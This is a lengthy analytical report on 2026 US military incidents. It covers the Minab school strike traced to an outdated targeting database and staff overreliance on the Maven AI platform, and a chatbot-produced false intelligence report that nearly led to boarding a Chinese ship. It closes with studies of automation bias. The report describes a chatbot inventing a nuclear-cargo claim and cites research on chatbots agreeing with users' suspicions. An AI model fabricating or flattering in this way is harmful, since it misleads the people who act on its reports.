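The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which is not public but was reviewed by Bloomberg. The new edition still describes MIDB as the authoritative store of target intelligence and the national database for target lists and no-strike lists.

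Keeping both lists in one database weakens one of the main checks. If MIDB describes a school as a naval facility, a search of its no-strike list will probably find nothing, because both lists contain the same mistake. Wes Bryant, who led the assessment of civilian harm at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. The centre had been working to update it but stopped after the 2025 cuts.

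The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is meant to automate more of the work, but the replacement is years behind schedule. Staff now use both systems, though authoritative targeting data still relies on MIDB. Finishing MARS would not necessarily have saved the school, because at least two of the systems in which analysts record remarks about images have had no connection to the authoritative database, and someone would also have had to build that link.

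Officials had found outdated target data before. In the mid-2010s some of the data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2020 Congress's auditors at GAO wrote that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs". Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that even in 2017 he could barely find anyone to do it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

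An earlier effort on North Korea gives a rough idea of how long a proper update takes. When relations worsened in 2017, staff began refreshing several thousand outdated targets, and updating the critical information took more than a year. If "several thousand" means 3,000, they updated at most about 12 each working day. At that rate, 1,000 Iranian targets would have taken about four months.

### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

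American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Airwars found that the opening days of the campaign covered more sites than the start of any other recent American or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza. The Pentagon's count reached 13,000 targets within weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item summarising reporting by The Atlantic.

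Many of the first day's targets had been on lists for years, so staff did not have to find and check all of them that day. But hundreds of new locations were added in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Then, in the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets.

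The officials also said that staff in earlier conflicts needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and judge how each one served the operation's aims, but that before the attack on Iran, staff did much of this in several minutes with the Maven Smart System. Staff could have used the hours saved to recheck old records, but the officials gave no indication that anyone did.

Planners had a serious military reason for speed, which was to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Slower attacks on Iranian launch sites might have led to more American deaths.

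The argument is weaker for fixed targets in a war whose starting date Washington could choose. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as acting quickly in the middle of a fight. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare one target with a current image, 17 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day.

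Planners could also have delayed strikes on the fixed targets with the oldest records by a day or two. Iran closed its schools half an hour before the missiles hit Minab, so a strike on the same building the next day would probably have killed far fewer people, even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

### The checks before the strike

Several checks might have stopped the strike. The public evidence on each is uneven, and most of it comes from leaks.

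| Check | Required? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the database record | Routine | Staff looked at the building several times after 2019 but corrected nothing |
| Alerts about old intelligence | Built into the platform | Commanders reportedly set them aside |
| Vetting by the intelligence agencies | Optional | Unknown |
| Legal review and validation | Yes | No public account |
| No-strike list | Yes | Target developers did not know of a school there |
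| Review by civilian-harm staff | Optional, but usual in recent years | Not done |
| Human review in the last 24 to 48 hours | Normal practice | Unknown |
| Comparison of old and new images by software | On request | Unknown |

The most damaging allegation is that the Pentagon's target-development platform warned users to recheck old intelligence, and senior commanders disregarded the warnings. CNN reported this in July, relying on three unnamed people, and Aydogan (2026) summarised the report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, and had not finished the fixed ones when the war began.

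That order made sense for finding launchers, which move. But a building can change use without moving, and its old coordinates will still look correct.

The alerts may have been less informative than they sound. If half of 1,000 targets carried one, staff had 500 records to recheck, and perhaps only a handful of those described a school or clinic as a military site. Commanders who saw warnings on so many targets could easily have treated them as routine. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason for going ahead. A better rule would have kept a flagged target off the first day's list until somebody had looked at a recent image of it.

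Central Command vetted targets before the war, but reporters could not establish whether it put them to a formal vote of the four intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping that step would be "unthinkable" for the first day of a campaign.

If the agencies did vote, they might still have approved the target. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Central Command produced the target's coordinates from outdated DIA information. The DIA would therefore have been checking the folder against its own outdated information. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was better placed to object because it holds the satellite images.

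The lawyers probably had no reason to object either. Former officers told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been removed from the list, but the lawyers would have seen a naval facility. In the last day or two before the strike, reviewers could have asked for a software comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did.

Officials have said definitively that nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Cuts had left Central Command with one such specialist, but the officials told Bloomberg that commanders had also decided not to involve the teams in planning. The teams' maps of where civilians are would have been a separate source of information. If staff had five ten-hour days to review 1,000 targets, the earlier team of ten could have spent half an hour on each, while one person could have spent three minutes. Half an hour is long enough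 to find a school with a website, though the officials were unsure whether reviewers would have raised the alarm.

How long the decision took depends on when one starts counting. The compound had been on record as a military site for years, but the decision to strike it on the first day came shortly before the war. Nobody has published how much time anyone spent checking the school building in that final period, and it may have been none.

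### Maven's part in the error

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that intelligence staff had missed changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They said AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have prevented it.

Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting the software to flag old information or contradictions in the intelligence about a target. The officials could not say why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

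The two accounts are compatible, because Albergotti's sources were explaining where the error came from and the officials were explaining why nobody caught it. The error came from people, and the record would have been just as wrong if Maven had never existed. The building had become a school by 2018 at the latest, and an analyst left a remark in an unconnected tool in 2019. If the officials are right, overreliance on Maven removed a chance to find the mistake, because staff who believed the software was checking for old data had less reason to check themselves.

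People here apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. This differs slightly from the usual form of automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's wrong answer. The mistake is easy to make with software that combines more than 150 sources of data. A user who sees one tidy entry on a map may assume that the program has compared the sources, when it has only put them in the same place.

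Palantir's denial is therefore probably correct but incomplete. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Someone at Central Command or Palantir should have made sure that users knew what Maven did not check. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-reviews the underlying intelligence, which suggests that such a check was feasible before the war.

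The officials' account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If commanders overrode explicit alerts about old data, it seems odd that their staff were relying on Maven to provide them. The alerts may have appeared in the platform where analysts develop targets, while other people worked only in Maven and never saw them. In that case, showing the alerts in Maven too would help. If the same people saw the alerts and went ahead, better software would make little difference, and commanders would need a rule against overriding a warning without a fresh check.

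Maven may also have helped put the school on the first day's list. Staff entered the site into the software along with other candidates, and the site was then recommended as a first-day target, though Bloomberg's account does not make clear whether the software or a person recommended it. The IRGC's navy was already high on Central Command's list, so planners working by hand might have chosen the same compound. But without the software they might have prepared fewer targets in the time they had, and perhaps kept to sites they knew better.

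Claims about Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, vary even more. The New York Times reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Air Force Times describes it as ranking targets semi-autonomously and drafting legal justifications for strikes. None of these accounts shows that Claude handled the Minab record. If it did draft a justification for this target, it presumably worked from the description of a naval base.

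Some headlines overstate the evidence. NDTV's headline blames an AI "kill chain" for the strike, though the officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several failures. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* more accurately says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight than Albergotti's because they took part in the investigation and spoke after most of it was complete. But they were anonymous, and nobody outside the government can yet check their account against the report.

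### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published a report (A/HRC/63/61) that covered the strike. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, quotes its conclusion that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The mission said this failure "went beyond mere negligence", because those responsible knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

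The first part of the finding seems well supported, since the American military had satellites, internet access and several years in which to check. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Recklessness is harder to establish because it depends on what people knew. An analyst's remark that never reached commanders is not evidence of what they knew. The alerts would be much stronger evidence, since a commander who overrides a warning about old records knows that some descriptions may be wrong. But knowing that a few of 1,000 targets may be wrong is not quite the same as knowing of a substantial risk at one particular building. A criminal court would also require more proof than "reasonable grounds".

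The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Iran also had a duty to protect civilians. Amnesty, which called the strike unlawful, urged the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military sites where feasible. A school beside a base is in danger even when an attacker is accurate. But American planners still had to check which buildings were military, regardless of Iran's choice of site.

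Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged at a briefing on 10 March that Iran was launching attacks from schools. A school used this way can lose its protection. But the leaked findings do not suggest that this was why American forces struck the building in Minab, since the people who developed the target apparently did not know it was a school.

### Known within hours, unexplained after nine months

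Parts of the military learned of the error quickly. The table combines leaked accounts with public statements.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Some Pentagon staff know within hours that American forces hit the school | 0 |
| By 7 March | The first two stages of damage assessment point to American responsibility | 7 |
| 11 March | News outlets publish leaked preliminary findings | 11 |
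| April | An investigating general submits a report to Central Command | 32 to 61 |
| 17 September | The UN mission publishes its finding | 201 |
| Mid-October | Sources say the Pentagon will hold the report until after the midterm elections | About 230 |
| 22 November | The Pentagon has still given no cause | 267 |

One of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. On 11 March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, assigned the investigation to an Air Force general from outside his command.

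President Trump told reporters in March that Iran had carried out the strike. He suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, though no American official has offered evidence that it does. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted that anyone could ever say what had happened.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported that military leaders had still not ordered the third and last stage of battle damage assessment in early July. In this stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, which might have helped the military learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said that the DIA almost always does this soon after a noteworthy strike. They also said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could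 see it.

An American official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that agencies with a role in the strike should not take part. This argument has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the outdated information and would have been reviewing its own work. But excluding the DIA from the judgement about blame did not require withholding the lessons from officers who were choosing new targets. The United States began another series of strikes on Iran in July.

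Cohen's sources suspected that senior leaders also wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025. That year a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted the president by finding that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources were inferring this motive, though the director's dismissal would give any agency a reason to be cautious.

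The official also defended the delay in publishing the investigation, saying that Central Command needed to look further after receiving the report in April because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. But by September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* then reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest, though they had not set a date.

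No release seems to have followed the elections. On 2 December CBS News described an American investigation into a different attack, the drone strike in Kuwait on the war's second day. Army officers had briefed the families of the soldiers killed there on the investigation's contents in November.

By 5 December, 280 days after the strike on the school, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. It had accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike within 19 days. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper in May that the military had quickly acknowledged such mistakes in the past, even when it needed longer to work out how to prevent them. Smith's point seems right, because the military knew enough in the first week to acknowledge the mistake.

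The publicly known corrections are modest. Palantir's new function in Maven has reportedly caught some anomalies, though it is not known when Central Command started using it. Bloomberg reported that in June the Pentagon introduced an AI effort similar to automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps. By July Central Command had refilled a few of its lost civilian-harm posts, according to Straight Arrow News. The DIA did not directly address Bloomberg's questions about MIDB or the mislabelled school. Nobody has said publicly whether DIA analysts have rechecked the other old Iranian records or connected the tool that held the 2019 remark. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have signalled they will investigate the handling of the war, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

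## The false AI report about a Chinese ship, spring 2026

The Minab strike resulted from people's failure to update a record, and nobody caught the mistake in time. Later in the same war, a chatbot introduced an error into an American intelligence report. An analyst reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air and American forces were about to intercept the ship when officials checked the underlying intelligence and found that the claim was false.

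Nearly all the public evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to CNN, four of whom knew about the incident itself. Lillis and Cohen (2026) published their account, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, on 18 September.

### From a ship's manifest to a boarding team

The analyst started with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the analyst worked for Special Operations Command and asked a chatbot to assess the intelligence. It is unclear whether the analyst was based in Hawaii.

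The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications. Its output wrongly identified the cargo as being for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to board the ship. They halted the operation before any action at sea, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

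Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The table draws on Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which includes a long extract from CNN's story, and on the summary in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

| Claim | CNN's sources for it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
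| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |
| Younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny | Several |

The claim about a war is therefore one person's judgement and is hard to assess. An armed boarding would have angered Beijing, but a war would have required further decisions by both governments. In 1993 American officials accused the Chinese ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China had agreed to that search, so a surprise boarding in wartime would have been more dangerous. The Yinhe case also shows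 that American intelligence was wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo long before chatbots existed.

Many outlets repeated CNN's story, but they added almost no independent evidence, and some changed the details. The headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* described weapons components as "nuclear arms on board". Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* described a planned attack, although CNN's sources had described an interception. A reader who saw ten such articles might think ten newsrooms had confirmed the incident. Military staff can make the same mistake when several documents draw on one faulty report.

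### Why the report was convincing

*Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian version of the story, noted that military officials tend to trust standard intelligence reports. They had good reason to when analysts wrote every report themselves. Analysts usually had to read the sources first, and a colleague might then read the draft, so the format was indirect evidence that somebody had done this work. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds from an unchecked claim.

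Intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce and share information faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. As a result, officers may be trusting reports that no one has checked. For example, if an office has enough analysts to check the 100 reports it issues each week, and AI lets it issue 300 with the same staff, 200 go out unchecked. All 300 look alike, so officers who learned to trust the office's reports when all of them were checked will now trust too many.

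The claim was probably also more convincing because the chatbot used both public information and intercepted signals, which readers may assume independently supported the conclusion. But the public information might have shown only where the ship was going, and the intercepts only who had ordered the goods. In that case, neither source contained anything about nuclear weapons, and the chatbot added that connection itself.

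Using AI again to format the report did not guard against the error, because the analyst apparently asked it to present the finding, not to test it. Formatting may have made the error worse if the chatbot first answered that the cargo "could" have a nuclear use and the formatted report left out that doubt. Nobody has published either version, so this is only a possibility.

As the report circulated, people became more confident in it at each step without getting more evidence. To an officer who received it, it looked like an ordinary intelligence document. A pilot ordered to take off could reasonably assume that headquarters had checked the claim. Errors had compounded in a similar way among the Patriot batteries in 2003.

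The analyst was probably not unusual in accepting the answer. Defense One (2026) described research at the Wharton business school that found people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. Some users followed the model even when they knew it was wrong. Researchers at Princeton found that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user can create false confidence. If the analyst already suspected the ship and asked a leading question, the chatbot might have confirmed the suspicion.

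### What a trail to the sources would have revealed

A language model sometimes presents false or invented content as fact, an error commonly called a hallucination. One defence is to link every claim in a report to its source, so that a reviewer can compare the two. The example below is invented, because the real report is secret.

| Claim in the report | Source given | What a reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
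| The ship left a certain port on 3 April | Public ship-tracking data | The data supports the claim |
| The manifest lists vacuum pumps | Intelligence from Hawaii | The manifest supports the claim |
| The buyer works for a weapons programme | An intercepted message | The message names another company with a similar name |
| The pumps are for making nuclear weapons | None | The chatbot inferred this |

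A reviewer would spot the last problem almost immediately because the claim has no source. The mistake about the buyer takes longer to find because the reviewer has to read the source. Even if every source were accurate, someone would still need to know what the pumps were for. Food-packaging factories and uranium enrichment plants both use vacuum pumps, so a reviewer without technical knowledge might accept an accurately sourced report that drew the wrong conclusion from the manifest.

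CNN's sources said the chatbot misidentified the material on board. It may have invented a cargo, misread a document or drawn a bad inference from a correct one, so it is unclear how hard the error would have been for a reviewer to find. But a complete record of how the report was produced should at least have shown that the nuclear claim came from the chatbot. Officials apparently did not know AI had helped to produce the report until they examined it closely.

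The best time for this check was before the analyst sent the report. If the report contained 12 factual claims and each took five minutes to compare with its source, the check would have taken an hour. The analyst could have asked the chatbot for citations, but a person would still have had to open them, because a chatbot can cite a document that does not support its claim. Without a list of sources, officials had to trace the claims back to the evidence themselves just before the boarding.

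A record of sources is also useful after someone finds an error. The false report had gone to many people, and some may have copied its claim into other documents. If those documents recorded their sources, staff could find and correct each copy. Otherwise the claim might stay in military archives, where another analyst's chatbot could later find it and treat it as genuine intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone formally withdrew the report.

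### Why officials caught it

The check caught the error, though very late. Like the duty officers who recognised false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980, the officials compared a finished claim with the evidence behind it. They probably had much more time than those officers did. A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers about 340 nautical miles a day. Unless this one was close to port, commanders could have waited several hours and still had the chance to stop it, whereas a missile crew or a ship's captain under attack can't wait that long.

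The stakes probably helped as well. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single, unusual operation that could have led to a clash with a nuclear power, so senior officials had good reason to ask how good the intelligence was. The school in Minab, by contrast, was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, and its database entry looked routine.

The officials also had access to the original intelligence. The leader of a boarding team would normally receive the finished report but might not be allowed to see the intercepted signals behind it. Reviewers who had only the report might have found nothing wrong, just as a second reader may miss an outdated description in a target folder that is internally consistent.

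Even without the review, the military would probably have discovered the error soon after boarding the ship, because the team could have looked at the cargo. The confrontation with China would already have begun, but commanders could still have released the ship. A missile strike gives no such chance to discover a mistake before people die.

It's unclear why the officials looked again. If a standing rule required someone to check the original intelligence before any boarding, the military could expect to catch similar errors in future. But if one officer happened to notice an odd phrase, a similar report might get through next time. A rule requiring the check before the aircraft took off would have worked better.

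### What the military has not explained

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the incident, telling The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports but remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

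The same official said that the military assesses "hundreds of potential threats" around the world on any given day. Checking that many would still be possible. If there were 300 threats and each took half an hour to compare with the original sources, 15 analysts working ten-hour shifts could check them all. The ship's case was also urgent enough to justify checking it first.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government chatbot. Most accounts say the chatbot itself combined secret signals intelligence with public information, which suggests that it ran on a classified network, but The Indian Express says the analyst fed both kinds of information into it. If the analyst typed secrets into a public chatbot, that would have been a serious security breach as well as an intelligence error.

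A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, using a government tool rather than a commercial one may have made little difference to the risk of a false answer, though the particular model could still matter because newer models generally make fewer such mistakes. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* pointed to GenAI.mil, a platform that Hegseth had promoted for research and formatting documents. The analyst used AI for much the same tasks, but nobody has shown that the analyst used GenAI.mil.

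Nobody has published how long commanders took to act on the report or how much of that time was spent checking it. Officials caught the error before the boarding, but the public learned of it only from CNN's story, some three to six months later. The military has announced no change in procedure that would prevent a similar report, so there is no correction time to give.

Chinese analysts used the incident to call for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned about putting speed before verification. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but it was not an official response from Beijing.

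### Earlier errors and the lack of a common standard

One of CNN's sources said there had been other hallucinations like this one since AI tools spread through the intelligence community. The source gave no number, and any count would include only the errors that somebody noticed. It is unclear whether any of the earlier errors affected an operation.

Even rare errors could matter because the department uses AI so heavily. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million people in the department had used GenAI.mil within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. Thirty million prompts would be about 200,000 a day. Most presumably had nothing to do with intelligence. But if one in 1,000 contributed to an intelligence report, and one in 100 of those reports contained a false claim that the analyst missed, two bad reports would go out every day. The last two rates are invented, and the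 Pentagon does not seem to have published real ones.

Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and safety standards, and have no common standard for verifying AI output. These inconsistencies persisted as Hegseth pressed for faster adoption under a strategy he released in January 2026. Schuler (2026) pointed out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the department has a general principle that its AI should be traceable. But that principle does not necessarily specify what an analyst should check before sending a report.

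There is a reasonable case for letting organisations choose their own tools, because a special operations analyst and a logistics clerk need different ones. But a common rule for intelligence reports could require analysts in every organisation to mark any conclusion that came from AI and name the person who compared it with the original source.

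## How often people catch a machine's mistakes, and how much they can check

A rule requiring a named person to check each AI conclusion against its source helps only if that person has time to look for mistakes and notices them. Psychologists can measure how often people notice a machine's mistakes by planting some in experiments. The time available depends mainly on the numbers of targets and reviewers, so simple arithmetic gives a good estimate.

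### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

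People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the AI's advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A moderate background apparently made people more willing to defer to the AI. But a changed answer can be an improvement, so these rates do not measure how often people followed bad advice.

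Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the AI-advised rounds, including those where the advice was right.

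The cadets were also much better at the task. During practice they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes people who get into West Point, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training caused the gap.

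Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably too high. Only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds should have included correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean they rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice they received. The count more likely includes cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it.

The test could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software gives no warning, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

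### When people have nothing to check against

People deferred far more often in a simulation of drone warfare. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

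| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants did worse than chance. When the robot agreed with them, people in both groups became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text. Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

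These rates cannot be compared directly with the cadets' 8.3%. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas the cadets' figure seems to cover every round with wrong advice, even when a cadet had already made the same mistake. But the gap is large, and a likely reason is that the cadets could look at the aircraft again. The drone participants had to rely on their memory of a glimpse that lasted less than a second, and they rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Deferring would have been sensible if they had been right about that, but they had no evidence that the robot was capable, and nobody told them whether it had been right in earlier rounds.

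The researchers stress that their task does not resemble real target identification. Even so, the participants were rather like officers who receive a finished intelligence report but cannot see the intercepts behind it.

People's accounts of their own trust may be a poor guide to their behavior. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned a robot's moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. People may resist a machine's moral advice more than its assessment of an image. But in the drone simulation, most participants deferred to the robot although they had heard it was fallible.

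### Whether trained people do better

When the US Navy developed a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, it had to decide how much computer advice to give them. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then gave them a paper chart of missiles that could reach a newly discovered target. Each student chose a missile once with the computer's rankings and once without. For half of the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because the computer lacked a piece of intelligence.

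The students decided much faster with the rankings (partial eta squared 0.374, a large effect), but not significantly more accurately. Those given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those given a right one (p = 0.024) but took no longer, so the conflict between the ranking and the intelligence apparently didn't make them stop and think. In another strike-planning experiment, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues found that people used the automation more often when short of time, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem (*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*).

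Experts, like students, can fail to recognise bad advice. Medicine offers a useful comparison because researchers can test experts on cases with known answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

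Other results are milder. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. On those figures, the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time. That is an argument for such tools, but average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and in targeting, wrongly approving a strike on a school is far worse than overlooking a depot.

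Trained staff differ from volunteers in ways that could push the result in either direction. They know the subject, can ask colleagues and will have to answer for the outcome, but they may also be exhausted. In a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, software that pointed out possible targets did not improve alert participants' performance, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

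Reliable software may be harder to supervise than the error-prone software used in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The mammogram readers saw wrong advice in 12 of 50 cases, and the drone participants saw it in about half. A reviewer who sees one wrong target in 100 gets far less practice at rejecting them. Military training can make this worse, as it did for Patriot crews, who were taught to trust their computer. Experiments with volunteers are therefore good evidence that people defer to bad advice, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a particular targeting staff will do so.

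### What made people more careful

Experience with the task seems to help. In the nine-country experiment, people who identified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so over 25% of the time. Cadets also considered how well an adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Telling operators where a system has and hasn't been tested takes little effort.

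Warnings about machine error have had mixed results. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it, and warning them about AI error reduced how much of its bias they adopted. However, most people still deferred to the robot even though it admitted that it was fallible. A warning probably works better when it identifies which cases to doubt and people can examine those cases.

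Designers can also leave out the recommendation. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain dropped the rankings from the next Tomahawk prototype but let the computer keep working out which missiles could reach the target. This was sensible because fuel and distance are easy to calculate, while the best choice may depend on intelligence that the computer lacks. Cummings and Guerlain also cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. The researchers recommended that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display information without telling the pilot what to do.

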